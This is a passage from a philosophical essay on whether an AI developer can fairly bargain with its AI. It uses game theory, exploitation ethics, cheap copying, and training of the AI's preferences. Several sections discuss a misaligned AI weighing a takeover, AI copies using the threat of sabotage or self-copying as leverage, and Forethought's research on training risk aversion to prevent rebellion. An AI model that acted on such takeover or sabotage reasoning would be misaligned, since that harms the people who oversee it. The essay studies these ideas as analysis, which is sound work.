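The non-worseness claim challenges all these accounts. According to this claim, a deal cannot be morally worse than no deal if the stronger side had a right not to deal, the weaker side consents, both benefit and nobody else is harmed. In *The Exploitation of Work*, Berkey describes how people use it to defend sweatshops. They argue that a factory owner has a right not to hire a poor worker, and that she freely takes a job that pays about twice what she earned before. Hiring her is therefore no worse than not hiring her, so it must also be permissible. A developer can likewise argue that it could have left the AI idle, that the AI accepted 15 units, and that both are better off.

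**The right not to deal.** The developer may have a right to leave the AI idle, but that doesn't imply a right to retrain it. A developer that threatened to retrain the AI cannot justify its conduct simply by saying that it would have been permissible to leave the AI idle.

Even a developer that made no threat may not be free to refuse every deal. Berkey and Joe Horton argue that people well placed to help may have a duty to benefit some of the vulnerable, without owing it to anyone in particular. A sweatshop owner who could make $200,000 a year by paying as little as possible might have to accept $100,000 and spend the rest on wages or other benefits for the poor. Similarly, a developer might be free to leave any one AI idle but still have a duty to benefit some of the AIs it has made. Taking 85 units from the AI it chose to work with would then breach that duty. The argument is weaker here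 than for sweatshops, because poverty is bad for workers, but it is not obvious that idleness is bad for an AI.

Ferguson (2024) argues in *Exploitation's grounding problem* that valid consent cancels the wrong of unfair terms. He once planned to sell a neighbour a watch worth about $75 for $20, but gave it to her for nothing instead. If people may sell their goods at a fair price and may also give them away, he asks, why can't they validly agree to an unfair price in between? He thinks the same reasoning applies to labour. His view departs from the common one that the unfair division itself makes exploitation wrong.

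Ferguson recognises that fraud, extreme pressure and coercion can make consent invalid. On his definition, coercion requires a threat to do something impermissible. If retraining the AI would be impermissible, its agreement to 15 units is invalid and the developer still wrongs it by imposing unfair terms. If retraining would be permissible, the AI can validly accept the same terms. So for Ferguson, whether the developer wrongs the AI depends less on the AI's share than on whether the developer may retrain it. Fraud is a particular risk because the developer may control what the AI knows about its alternatives. Another problem is whether consent counts when the developer trained the AI to give it.

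An AI that gives away its work may still differ from one that accepts 15 units because it cannot get more. Ferguson agrees that gifts and bad bargains differ in the giver's attitude. But the other side may be unable to tell them apart, and he thinks it would be strange if a private attitude determined whether a deal was permissible. This is a good reason not to blame a developer that honestly mistakes the AI's reluctance for generosity, but it is a weaker defense of a developer that has just bargained the AI down from 35 units to 15, since that developer has seen the AI try to get more.

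In *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory*, Wenner and Gray (2026) object that the stronger side often helps create the situation in which a bad deal counts as a benefit, which they call stage setting. For example, American business groups warned that a proposed Chinese labour law would be too expensive, and the final draft protected workers less. Drug companies promoted trade rules requiring strong patents, which raised the price of many essential medicines. People who can't afford treatment may then agree to join drug trials for fewer benefits, since access to healthcare is one of their main reasons for joining.

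Suppose another company would have given the AI 40 units, but the developer lobbied successfully for a law that bars AIs from working for anyone except their owners. The AI then gets nothing unless it deals with the developer. An offer of 15 looks like a gain, but the AI would be 25 units better off without the law. The developer can also spend part of its 85 units defending the law, which keeps the AI's position weak the next time they bargain.

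Wenner and Gray contrast corporations that shape their workers' alternatives with a tow-truck driver who merely comes across a stranded motorist. A developer is more like the corporation, because it made the AI and decides what the AI can do instead of working. But stage setting, as Wenner and Gray define it, involves committing or taking advantage of injustice, so a critic of the developer would still have to show that the law, or the AI's lack of resources, is unjust. Wenner and Gray criticise how philosophers reason about exploitation and don't offer a theory of fair terms.

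**No harm to others.** An AI that accepts 15 units might make it harder for other AIs to get 35. Such effects can make the deal wrong, but Ferguson points out that the wrong is done to third parties, not to the AI that took the deal. Berkey thinks wrongs to third parties and wrongs to the worker are harder to separate in a labour market. Applicants who don't get the job still weaken the bargaining position of those who do, so an employer that profits from low wages takes advantage of all of them. The same might be true of idle AIs that could take over the work.

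Suppose all four conditions hold, because the developer made no threat, shaped nothing unjustly and harmed nobody else. The non-worseness claim still has a strong argument behind it. If we condemn the 85/15 split but allow idleness, we seem to prefer an outcome that is worse for both sides, and we blame a developer that gives its AI 15 units while excusing one that gives its AI nothing. Zwolinski similarly points out that after a disaster we blame people who sell generators at inflated prices but rarely blame those who stay at home. One could accept the comparison and conclude that staying at home, or leaving the AI idle, is worse than we thought.

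Wertheimer rejected the claim. As Richard explains, Wertheimer considered a husband who relies unfairly on his wife's care and housework. The man had no duty to marry her, and she may be better off married to him than single. But marriage gives him new obligations, so we should compare the marriage with an equal marriage rather than with being single. An ongoing relationship between an AI and the developer that controls it may create obligations too, though we can't learn from the analogy what they are.

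Michael Kates explains how working together can create such a duty. If one person supplies the kitchen and ingredients for a cake and another helps to bake it, the cake belongs to both of them. The owner of the kitchen didn't have to invite a helper, but if her fair share is a third, he isn't entitled to keep nine-tenths just because she was hungry enough to agree to it. Similarly, a developer could owe the AI nothing while it was idle and still owe it a fair share of the 100 units they produced together. I think this is the best reply to the non-worseness claim, because it explains why the duty begins only when the parties cooperate. It still requires a separate account of how much each side contributed.

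Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, look for a compromise. They always allow the parties to make a deal, but a much stronger party must bargain as if the weaker one had a better fallback. The rule applies when the weaker side is in dire need and the gap between the two fallbacks is too large. How large is too large depends on one's moral views. Guzmán and Munger exclude threats of direct harm, so suppose the developer had already planned to retrain any AI it couldn't use. The fallbacks are then worth 30 to the developer and −40 to the AI. If the parties follow Nash's solution, the results are:

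| Largest gap one would tolerate | Fallback to assume for the AI | Split (developer/AI) |
|---|---|---|
| any gap | −40 | 85/15 |
| 30 | 0 | 65/35 |
| none | 30 | 50/50 |

People who accept the compromise can therefore still disagree over 35 units.

### Whether anyone should intervene

Even if the terms are wrong, a government should not necessarily forbid them. Wertheimer distinguished the seriousness of the wrong, which he called its moral weight, from the reasons it gives the parties or society to act, which he called its moral force. The shop that doubles its price in a blizzard may act badly without doing anything the law should punish. Intervention may even hurt the person it is meant to protect, because the stronger side may go elsewhere if the rules make a deal too expensive. Wertheimer called this a diversion effect.

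In the running example, a regulator could require the developer to give the AI at least 35 units. The developer would still prefer the deal, because it would keep 65 and could get only 30 from another system. The same is true of any minimum below 70. Above that, the developer would use the other system, and the AI would lose its 15 units. But the regulator may not know these numbers. If another system were actually worth 70 units to the developer, even a minimum of 35 would end the deal.

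Wertheimer thought intervention could work when the stronger side has a monopoly. If the law stops the only available rescuer from charging an extortionate price, she may still do the rescue for a reasonable one. A developer that is the only possible employer for its AI is in a similar position, as long as fair terms leave the developer with more than its alternatives would. But in a highly competitive market, employers may have no profit to give up. Wertheimer also allowed a mildly paternalistic reason to intervene when the weaker side knows that a deal is better than nothing but does not know that better terms are available.

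Allen Wood proposes giving the weaker side more to fall back on, so that it has less need to accept a bad deal. For example, a government could forbid the developer to retrain the AI against its will and guarantee the AI 20 units if it refused to work. If the developer's fallback were another system, Nash's solution would then give the developer 55 units and the AI 45. This approach doesn't require anyone to set a fair price, but someone would have to fund the guarantee and decide which AIs should have it.

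## Does cheap copying reduce what an AI should receive?

The calculations so far have assumed one developer and one AI, but copying an AI may cost little more than the hardware to run it. If a government guaranteed 20 units to every AI that refused to work, the cost would rise from 20 to 180 units once a developer ran nine copies. If instead nobody gets anything without a deal and the job is still worth 100 units in total, standard theories give the nine identical copies anything from 0 to 90 units between them, depending on whether the copies can replace one another or must all agree.

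### When any one copy can do the job

With more than two parties, some of them can make a deal and leave the others out. Game theorists call any group of parties a coalition, and they start from what each coalition could produce by itself. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano 2007) explains two of the main ways to divide the output. The core contains every division that no coalition can improve on by breaking away. Under the Shapley value, each party receives the average of what it adds to the coalitions it might join.

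Suppose any one of the nine copies can do the whole job, and the parties provisionally agree on 91 units for the developer and 1 for each copy. The developer and one copy could drop the other eight, still produce 100 units, and divide the 8 units they saved. Any division that gives a copy something is unstable in the same way, because the developer can replace that copy with one that will take less. The core therefore contains only one division, in which the developer gets 100 units and the copies get nothing.

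To find the Shapley value, imagine that the ten parties enter a room in random order and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to what those present can produce. The developer adds 100 units unless it enters first, when there is no copy to work with. That happens one time in ten, so the developer gets 90 on average. A copy adds 100 only if it enters second, straight after the developer. The chance of that is 1/10 × 1/9, or one in 90, so each copy gets about 1.1 units and the nine share 10. With *n* copies, the shares are

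developer: 100*n*/(*n* + 1)  all copies together: 100/(*n* + 1)

A single copy would get 50, as in Nash's solution from the idle baseline, while 99 copies would share 1 unit.

The core and the Shapley value give different results for a spare copy. A ninth copy adds nothing when the other eight are present, so the core gives it nothing. The Shapley value gives it a share because it also counts the orders in which that copy would have been the only one available. The two methods give the same result in Serrano's example of a 100-seat parliament, where one party has 90 seats and five others have 2 each. Both give the large party all the power, because it can pass any law alone and the small parties never make a difference. The results differ for a spare copy because it does make a difference to a developer that has no other.

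Shapley derived his value from four conditions: the parties must divide the whole output, parties that add the same to every coalition must get the same, a party that never adds anything must get nothing, and the payments for two separate games must add up to the payments for the combined game. Serrano sees little moral content in the last condition, which mainly keeps the mathematics simple. But Peyton Young later reached the same value without it, by requiring that a party's pay depend only on what it adds to each coalition. Anyone who thinks pay should follow contribution therefore has some reason to give each copy 1.1 units.

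The developer has less reason to give an AI its Shapley value. Serrano presents the core as a prediction of what parties will do when they can form any group they like, and the Shapley value as a judgement about what they should get, though he admits that this oversimplifies. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, however, designed a bargaining procedure that leads to the Shapley value. A randomly chosen party proposes a division, and if anyone rejects it, the proposer may have to leave for good and take its resources with it. The developer would run the same risk of expulsion as any copy, so a developer that owns the hardware would not choose to agree to this procedure.

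Guardiola and Meca (2025), in *The Shapley value and the strength of weak players*, seek a division that recognises weak parties' contributions without giving anyone a reason to break away. They study big boss games, where nothing happens without one dominant party. In the core of such a game, each weak party gets between zero and what it adds when everyone else is present. Guardiola and Meca draw a line through the core from the division that is best for the boss to the one that is best for the weak parties, and choose the point on it nearest the Shapley value. With nine identical copies, however, each copy adds nothing to the other eight, so the line shrinks to a single point and the copies get nothing by this method too.

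The copies could do better by bargaining as a bloc. If all nine did so, the developer would face one party again and the split would be 50/50. Even without a bloc, a copy could still get half if the developer could talk to only one copy at a time. Turning to another copy would then be an outside option worth 50 units to the developer, since the next copy could also hold out for half. Under the outside-option principle, the first copy would therefore still get 50. But a developer that decides when each copy runs can easily offer the job to all nine at once and accept the lowest bid.

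### When all nine copies must agree

Now suppose the job fails unless all nine copies take part. No coalition that leaves anyone out can produce anything, so the core contains every division of the 100 units in which nobody gets less than zero. If the parties join in random order, only the last to join adds anything. Each of the ten parties is last one time in ten, so the Shapley value gives the developer 10 units and the copies 90 in total.

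A version of Nash's solution leads to the same split. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, dropped Nash's symmetry axiom, so that one side can have more weight than the other. Kalai proved that these unequal solutions are exactly the ones you get by applying Nash's ordinary, equal solution to a bargain in which one or both sides have been replicated.

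In the example, suppose all nine copies want computing time for the same project, so that each counts the whole amount the project receives as its own gain. If the developer gets *d* units and the project gets *a*, the product of the ten parties' gains is

*d* × *a*⁹, where *d* + *a* = 100

Moving a small amount from the developer to the project lowers the first factor by a proportion of 1/*d* per unit and raises the second by 9/*a* per unit. The product is largest when these two rates are equal, so *a* is nine times *d*. The project gets 90 units and the developer gets 10.

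Many jobs fall between these extremes. The table shows what the nine copies get in total if a job needs some of them, no matter which.

| Copies the job needs, out of nine | Copies' total in the core | Copies' total under the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 |
| 8 | 0 | 80 |
| 9 | anything from 0 to 100 | 90 |

The Shapley value rises by 10 units with each extra copy the job needs. In the core, one spare copy leaves all nine with nothing, because the developer can threaten to leave out any one of them. A developer that can make a spare at any time therefore has little to fear from jobs that need many copies. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company whose AI splits a problem into parts and gives each part to a copy that exists only until it has solved it. Every part may be essential, but if one copy refuses its part,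 the company can start another.

Copies are more likely to have a real veto when they can do damage than when they can only withhold labour. One willing copy may be enough to finish a project, but if any running copy could ruin it, the developer needs all nine to hold back. Even then, the developer could switch off eight copies before talks began and bargain with the last one for a 50/50 split. The AI side can expect 90% of the gains only if the developer cannot reduce the number of vetoes.

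It is also doubtful that nine copies with the same goal should have nine times the weight of one. If the copies all consent or refuse together, neither side can do anything it couldn't do with one AI, yet the AI side's share rises from 50 to 90. Weighting by the number of copies would also give an AI a reason to copy itself before every negotiation, since 99 copies with a veto each would get 99 units. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) describes the same difficulty in elections. Once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

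Bargaining as a bloc therefore raises the copies' total from nothing to 50 when any one of them could do the job, but lowers it from 90 to 50 when each of them has a veto.

### The competitive price of copied labour

Wertheimer judged fair terms by the competitive price, which can be found from the core. In *The Assignment Game I*, Shapley and Shubik studied markets in which each participant buys or sells one indivisible thing, such as a house. They proved that the outcomes in the core correspond exactly to the prices at which supply equals demand. For nine copies and one developer with one job, that price is zero.

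A copy's pay depends on whether copies or developers are scarcer. If ten developers each wanted one of the nine copies, they would bid the pay up to 100 units, or to 70 if each could use another system worth 30. With eight developers, the pay would fall to zero. With nine, any common rate between zero and that maximum would balance supply and demand. But if anyone can make another copy whenever the pay exceeds the cost of running it, copies won't stay scarce, and the pay will fall to that cost.

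The economist Robin Hanson has written about this since the 1990s, mostly in relation to uploads, or ems, which are computer models of particular human brains. He told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of the hardware for one em, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it took to get two capable ems to compete for the work. Suppose the hardware costs 2 units, training cost 90, and the ems would compete without any further pay. The wage would be 12 units with nine copies and 2.1 with 900. If the developer owns the hardware and paid for the training, it would in effect pay this wage to itself, and the AI would have nothing left for its own projects.

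*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how copying could push wages toward subsistence. It imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and agrees to be copied as long as the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copy could even borrow the money to buy its own hardware. She keeps making copies until the wage falls to the lowest she thinks acceptable. If even a few uploads think this way, wages across the profession would fall to the minimum that one of them will accept, and many of the remaining lawyers would be copies of her. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with unusually low demands. Over time, wages might approach subsistence, the level below which a copy could not keep itself running productively.

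How soon this happens depends on what else the work requires. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first raise human wages by making people more productive, but lower them once they can take over most jobs. Epoch AI describes how wages can also fall if labour grows much faster than factories, roads and other capital, because each extra worker then adds less. The running example is an extreme case, since a second copy adds nothing.

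Even if copies earned low wages, humans could live well above subsistence because they would own land, capital and large numbers of robots, according to Econlib's restatement of Hanson's view. This would divide the gains very unequally between the workers and their owners. Hanson points out that taxing uploads to compensate people who lost their jobs would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if each copy is counted separately.

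### Is a price near zero fair?

One argument for giving a cheaply copied AI less is that abundant things are cheap even when people depend on them. A city's water supply may be worth more to its residents than anything else they buy, but a fair price for a litre is roughly what it costs to provide. Similarly, the job requires a copy of the AI, but any copy will do. If every copy received 35 units for work that another would do for 2, people would also have a reason to create copies just to collect the difference.

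Defenders of low wages make a similar argument about human workers. Richard quotes the philosopher Jason Brennan on "Unproductive Bob", who can produce only $1 of value an hour and so can expect to earn about $1. Brennan argues that employers aren't taking advantage of Bob, because they gain little by hiring him. The economist Arthur Pigou said that workers were exploited when they earned less than the value they added. Even by that standard, a copy that earns nothing isn't exploited if the developer has eight others, because its work adds nothing to what they could do.

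However, the nine copies together add 100 units. Pigou's test gives each copy zero because it measures what one copy adds when the other eight are working. Assuming that the others will work is reasonable for separate workers but less so for copies of one AI, which may all refuse for the same reason.

The argument from competition also requires buyers to compete. According to Richard, we have reason to think a competitive wage is fair because another employer would offer more if employers could afford it. A copy can't leave for another developer if its own developer owns it. Copying then increases competition among sellers while there is still only one buyer, so the low price doesn't show that the developer couldn't afford a higher one. It could pay 70 units and still do as well as it would with the system worth 30.

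A further objection is that the buyer creates the abundance of workers. If a town has many carpenters, no customer is putting special pressure on any of them. But if a customer could duplicate a carpenter whenever the carpenter asked for more money, the carpenter's weak position would result from that customer's power over her in particular. The developer has this power over its AI, so replaceability looks more like the special pressure that Wertheimer excluded than like an ordinary market condition.

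Copying an AI differs from training apprentices, which is one way employers often increase the supply of labour without wronging anyone. An apprentice is another person, who acquires the skill and can take it elsewhere, while a copy brings to the market only what the original already had. Whether the developer may use the original's own abilities to bargain against it depends on who has the right to make copies. We can't use the competitive price to decide who has that right, because the price depends on who has it. Printing another copy of a novel costs very little, yet novelists can earn a living because copyright stops other people from printing it. If the AI held the equivalent right and licensed a single copy, it could get 50 units from one developer or about 70 from several competing developers, whereas the competitive price is close to zero if the developer holds the right.

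Hanson expects some uploads to use such a right. A family of copies might let a central body decide how many more to make, to keep prices up and recover the cost of training. The developer also has a claim based on training costs, since it paid them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law may have to limit an AI instance's ability to sell the valuable intellectual property it embodies, because otherwise nobody would invest in training. This is a good reason to let developers recover their costs, with some allowance for the risk that training fails, but it doesn't justify paying the AI nothing after that. Bradley and Saad note that such systems would cost far more to develop than to run, so their creators could profit by selling the work of many copies.

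### Does it matter that the copies agree?

Hanson doesn't think falling wages would be bad from the uploads' own point of view. An upload who makes many poor copies of herself shows that she prefers them to one rich copy, much as parents accept the expense of having children. If the original chooses freely and the copies are glad to exist, it is hard to say who is wronged by the low wage.

Bostrom and Shulman consider nearly the same situation and are less reassured. They think nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give such consent. But they also think consent may not protect even an AI as capable as a human adult, partly because someone may have engineered the consent, and partly because an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass" if there were demand for compliant workers. The original's willingness to work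 for 1 unit would then set the pay for everyone in the trade, including AIs that would have held out for 35.

The developer's AI is more like the workers Bostrom and Shulman worry about than like Hanson's lawyer. The lawyer decides whether to copy herself and stops when the wage falls too low for her, whereas the developer makes the AI's copies and can choose to copy whichever AI asks for least. Hanson's argument from choice therefore applies only if the AI has a real say in how many copies there are.

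Bostrom and Shulman also suggest grounds for compensation that don't depend on the market. Early AIs that turn out to be misaligned may deserve compensation for the restrictions people place on them for public safety, and well-aligned ones may deserve it for the benefits they bring. Developers could preserve an AI's state and compensate it later, when doing so is safer. On this view, a developer would still owe the first copy if eight others existed, and might owe something to all nine.

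### The model, the instance or the persona

All these calculations require someone to decide how many parties there are. A model is the trained system, which the developer stores as a file. An instance is one running copy of it. A persona is a character with fairly stable aims that a model can adopt, and one model may have several. The next table starts from the idle baseline and treats each listed party as a separate bargainer.

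| Who counts as a party on the AI side | How they are related | Developer's share | AI side's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model | a single party | 50 | 50 |
| nine instances | any one can do the job | 100 (core) or 90 (Shapley) | 0 or 10 |
| three personas, with three instances each | any one can do the job | 100 (core) or 75 (Shapley) | 0 or 25 |
| two personas of one model | either can spoil the job | 33.3 (Shapley) | 66.7 |
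| nine instances | all must agree | 10 (Shapley or Kalai) | 90 |

The hardware, job and output could be the same in every row of the table. A developer would prefer to count interchangeable instances and an AI would prefer to count vetoes, so neither should decide alone which to count.

Whether copies of an AI compete with each other depends partly on what they want. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if an AI's goals are non-indexical, meaning they don't refer to the AI itself, its copies all have the same aims. If nine instances all want computing time for the same research project, none of them gains by offering to work for less than the others, because that only leaves less for the project. They act as one party without having to form a bloc. If each instance instead wants computing time for its own continued operation, their interests are separate, and they may compete until they receive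 nothing. Training could therefore change the number of parties by changing whether an AI's goals refer to itself.

Counting instances as separate parties has the disadvantage that a developer can easily change the number. If one instance does nine tasks in a row, the developer has dealt with one party, but if the developer clears the instance's memory after each task, it has arguably dealt with nine and can tell each one that a replacement is ready. An instance that ends with its task also has no use for payment unless it cares about something that outlasts it, such as the model, a later instance or a project.

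Counting only the model avoids this but may overlook the welfare of its instances. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, if it produces any. If they are right, and the instances can suffer or benefit, the bargain may have one party but affect nine individuals whose welfare matters. A developer acting out of prudence could then settle with the model for 50 units, while one concerned for the instances would also ask whether about 5.6 units each was enough for a good existence.

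Another test is who is held responsible when a copy breaks a promise. Hanson suggests that lenders might refuse credit to an upload if any copy in its family had deliberately defaulted, or might lend to the family as a whole. The law could also hold every copy liable for what one of them did, and families could insure themselves against the fines. Bostrom and Shulman compare related instances to the earlier and later stages of one person's life, and think they may share rights as well as responsibilities. A developer that would punish all nine copies when one broke an agreement is treating them as a single party, so it would be inconsistent to treat them as nine competitors when setting their pay.

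## Which preferences count when one side can retrain the other?

A developer can change an AI's share by deciding how many copies take part in the talks or what those copies want. None of the bargaining solutions depends on where a party's preferences came from, so training the AI before the talks can change the division without breaking any of the solutions' rules.

### The same job at three prices

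Suppose the developer can train the AI to have any of three sets of preferences, and the AI would do the job equally well with each. Each version bargains with the developer over 100 units from the idle baseline, and the developer values every unit equally. If the AI also values every unit equally, it gets 50 units under either solution.

The second version has diminishing returns, so each further unit matters less to it than the one before. Its utility is 10√*y*, where *y* is the number of units it receives. Nash's solution maximizes

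(100 − *y*) × 10√*y*

Moving a small amount to the AI lowers the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/(100 − *y*) per unit and raises the second at 1/(2*y*). The product is largest when the two rates are equal, so 2*y* = 100 − *y*, and the AI gets 33.3 units. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, both sides get the same fraction *s* of the utility they would have in their best deal, which is 100 for each. The developer therefore gets 100*s* units, and the AI gets 100*s*² units, the amount that gives it a utility of 100*s*. Since the two amounts add up to 100, *s* + *s*² = 1, so *s* is 0.618 and the AI gets 38.2 units.

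The third version values each unit equally up to 20 and wants nothing beyond that. Nash's solution gives the AI all 20, because the product of gains keeps rising until it has them. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each side the same fraction of its claim, which is 20 for the AI and 100 for the developer. Solving *y*/20 = (100 − *y*)/100 gives the AI 16.7 units, or 83.3% of what it wants.

| What the developer trains the AI to want | Nash split (developer/AI) | Kalai–Smorodinsky split (developer/AI) |
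|---|---|---|
| every unit equally | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| each further unit less | 66.7/33.3 | 61.8/38.2 |
| nothing beyond 20 units | 80/20 | 83.3/16.7 |

A higher limit on what the AI wants works like the law that capped its share. If the AI wanted at most 60 units, Nash's solution would still give it 50, but Kalai–Smorodinsky would give it 37.5.

### Why caution is expensive

In this theory, diminishing returns and risk aversion are the same thing. The second AI would be just as happy with 25 units for certain as with an even chance of 100 or nothing. Holding out for better terms risks a breakdown, and a party that dislikes risk will give up more to avoid one.

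This kind of training can push the AI's share arbitrarily close to zero. If the AI's utility from *y* units is *y* raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1, Nash's solution gives it 100*a*/(1 + *a*) units, which is 33.3 when *a* is one half and 10 when *a* is one ninth. A risk-neutral AI with bargaining weight *a* would get the same amount, so the training has the same effect as the unequal weights in Kalai's version of Nash's solution.

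Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, say it is widely accepted that the less risk-averse of two bargainers is tougher against every opponent. They argue that this result is fragile under both solutions, and can fail if one bargainer is more risk-averse than the other almost everywhere instead of everywhere. In an invented example of such a failure, an AI with the utility *y*^0.6 gets 37.5 units under Nash's solution. Another AI has a project that needs 10 units to start, so its utility is zero up to 10 units and √(*y* − 10) above that. The second AI is more risk-averse about every amount above 10 units, yet it gets 40.

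The result also depends on what the parties are dividing. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that risk aversion can help a bargainer when the agreement itself might leave it worse off than no deal. If the job could damage the AI, for example, a cautious AI might hold out for better terms than a bold one. In a model by the economist Martin Osborne, where the parties don't know everything about each other, greater risk aversion on one side can hurt the other, and a bargainer may want to seem more cautious than it is. But caution usually hurts a bargainer most in cases like that of a developer and an AI that divide a known amount of computing time and know each other's preferences.

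### Forethought's proposal to train for risk aversion

Forethought proposes such training as protection against rebellion. In its main example, a misaligned AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI is risk-neutral, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. Even if people were willing to offer that much, the AI would probably not believe them.

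Forethought recommends a form called constant absolute risk aversion, in which the utility of wealth *w* is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

The number α sets how risk-averse the AI is. Utility never rises above 1, so even an unlimited prize cannot make up for a noticeably lower chance of getting paid. Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar, a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars. It prefers to cooperate if

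0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

A payment of about $394 is enough, which is equivalent to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. This would do little to help an AI seize power, and developers could build a long record of paying it. Forethought suggests paying every running instance, because it is unclear whether one instance would care about money that went to another.

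The scheme works only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. Forethought accepts that this may not hold for extremely powerful AIs, and hopes that earlier, weaker ones can help align them. Making α too large also creates a safety risk, because an AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with near certainty than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

A developer could use ordinary training methods to make an AI risk-averse, such as describing it that way in the documents that set out its character or training it on answers to hypothetical gambles. Other methods involve real payments. In what Forethought calls resource lottery training, the AI chooses, for example, between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. The developer rewards the suitably cautious choice, runs the lottery, and lets the AI spend its winnings after some vetting. A second method pays the AI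 during its normal training, using a formula that makes maximizing reward equivalent to maximizing expected utility from the payments.

Early experiments have had partial success. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles only. Before this training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time when the stakes were astronomically high. After training with the best methods, it did so about 70% of the time, which is still too unreliable for a failsafe.

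Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models on first-person descriptions of a cautious character, including the statement "I am content with enough". This worked about as well as training on the gambles themselves, though much better on Google's Gemma models than on Qwen models. All four also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. If that made them impatient in bargaining too, it would lower their shares further.

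### A fair saving, or an advantage the developer made for itself?

Forethought's $394 is the smallest payment that would stop a rebellion, but the same preferences also lower the AI's share in an ordinary bargain. Suppose each of the 100 units is worth $100, and α is 0.01 per dollar. Nash's solution gives the AI about 4.6 units, or $457, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives it about 3.4. If the output were worth $1 million instead of $10,000, the AI's pay under Nash's solution would rise only to $921, and the developer would keep nearly all of the increase.

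This saving is easiest to defend as fair when the AI is dangerous. If nobody can credibly promise a risk-neutral AI half the universe, the alternative to a cheap deal is a fight. The AI also loses little by its own standards, because $457 gives it 99% of the utility it could get from unlimited wealth.

Arguing that the money does more good elsewhere requires comparing utilities whose units are arbitrary. With the square-root AI, the sum of the two utilities is largest when the AI gets 25 units if we write its utility as 10√*y*, but when it gets all 100 if we write it as 20√*y*.

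The AI in the running example is not dangerous in this way, and a 50/50 deal was available before the training. Training it to have diminishing returns moves 16.7 units to the developer under Nash's solution, and limiting its wants moves 30 units. The two sides produce no more than before in either case. This resembles what Wenner and Gray call stage setting, except that the developer changes what the AI wants instead of what it can get elsewhere.

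Safety alone doesn't determine how little payment the AI should be willing to accept. Forethought calculates that with α 10,000 times smaller, the AI would still cooperate for about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might be affordable for a very capable system. An AI that would cooperate for $394 could give the developer a larger safety margin for the same money, but only if the developer paid well above $394. Forethought recommends paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly in case developers misjudge the AI and partly because the AI's interests may matter morally.

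So a developer can get the safety benefit without keeping all of the saving. It could train the AI to have diminishing returns and still give it 50 units, which would raise the AI's utility from 57.7 to 70.7. This wouldn't help the AI that wants only 20 units, because it has no use for the other 30.

### Does trained consent make the terms fair?

An AI trained to want 20 units will readily agree to take 20. One view is that humans owe it nothing more. It gets everything it wants, so giving it more would satisfy none of its preferences, while the AI that valued every unit equally had to give up half its claim. It also doesn't seem to matter that someone else gave it these preferences, since people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Bostrom and Shulman think that designing AIs to have particular motives is not generally wrong. They also think that AIs able to judge their own creation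 should be designed so that they are likely to approve of having been created.

The opposing view compares the AI to people who have adapted to deprivation. Someone who has always been poor may stop wanting things she has no hope of getting, and say that she is satisfied. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Jon Elster compared them to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that we can't measure how well deprived people are doing by asking whether they are content, because this would make severe deprivation look acceptable.

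The comparison is imperfect because we can see that a poor person lacks food or medical care whatever she says she wants, but it is less clear what an AI lacks if it wants only 20 units. Bostrom and Shulman would still avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it approved of its own creation. Their rule would exclude the worst uses of trained consent, but an AI that is content with 20 units, or with one, may not be miserable.

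The AI's case is worse in another respect, because the developer chooses the AI's wants and gains from the choice, whereas a poor person's wants may shrink without anyone having planned it. Consent usually protects people because they can refuse bad terms. If the developer can train the AI to accept any terms, the AI's agreement no longer helps anyone tell good terms from bad.

This control could be direct, since Dhoot and colleagues use character descriptions to tell the model to treat α as "a setting rather than a fixed fact about me" and to adopt whatever value its developers or operator specify. In the $10,000 example, raising α tenfold just before the talks would cut the AI's pay from $457 to $69, and the AI would consent to either amount. Dhoot and colleagues designed the setting for safety and leave open whether people should be comfortable having created such agents.

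Someone who thinks that only preference satisfaction matters can therefore still reject the developer's argument from consent. The AI may have no unmet wants, but its agreement is not independent evidence that the terms are fair. That leaves the question of which preferences to use instead.

### Earlier preferences and neutral training

One answer is to use the preferences the AI had before retraining. If it valued every unit equally then, the developer would owe it 50 units, however little it wants now. This approach also makes clear that the AI lost out, because retraining was bad for it by its earlier preferences.

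But an AI that wanted little from the start has no earlier preferences to consult. If training produced many intermediate versions, someone has to choose which one to consult, and the earliest may have had no steady aims. A developer could also cheat by training an AI to want little and then using that version as the standard for later ones. The developer may also have retrained the AI because of its old preferences. If those included seizing power, the test would reserve resources for the goals that made the AI dangerous.

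It is also unclear how to compensate an AI after retraining changes its preferences. The AI that now wants 20 units cannot use 50, so the other 30 would have to go to projects that no running system cares about. Asking the AI before retraining it would avoid some of this problem. It might agree to be retrained if the developer set aside units for its existing projects, though it would be negotiating under the threat of being retrained anyway.

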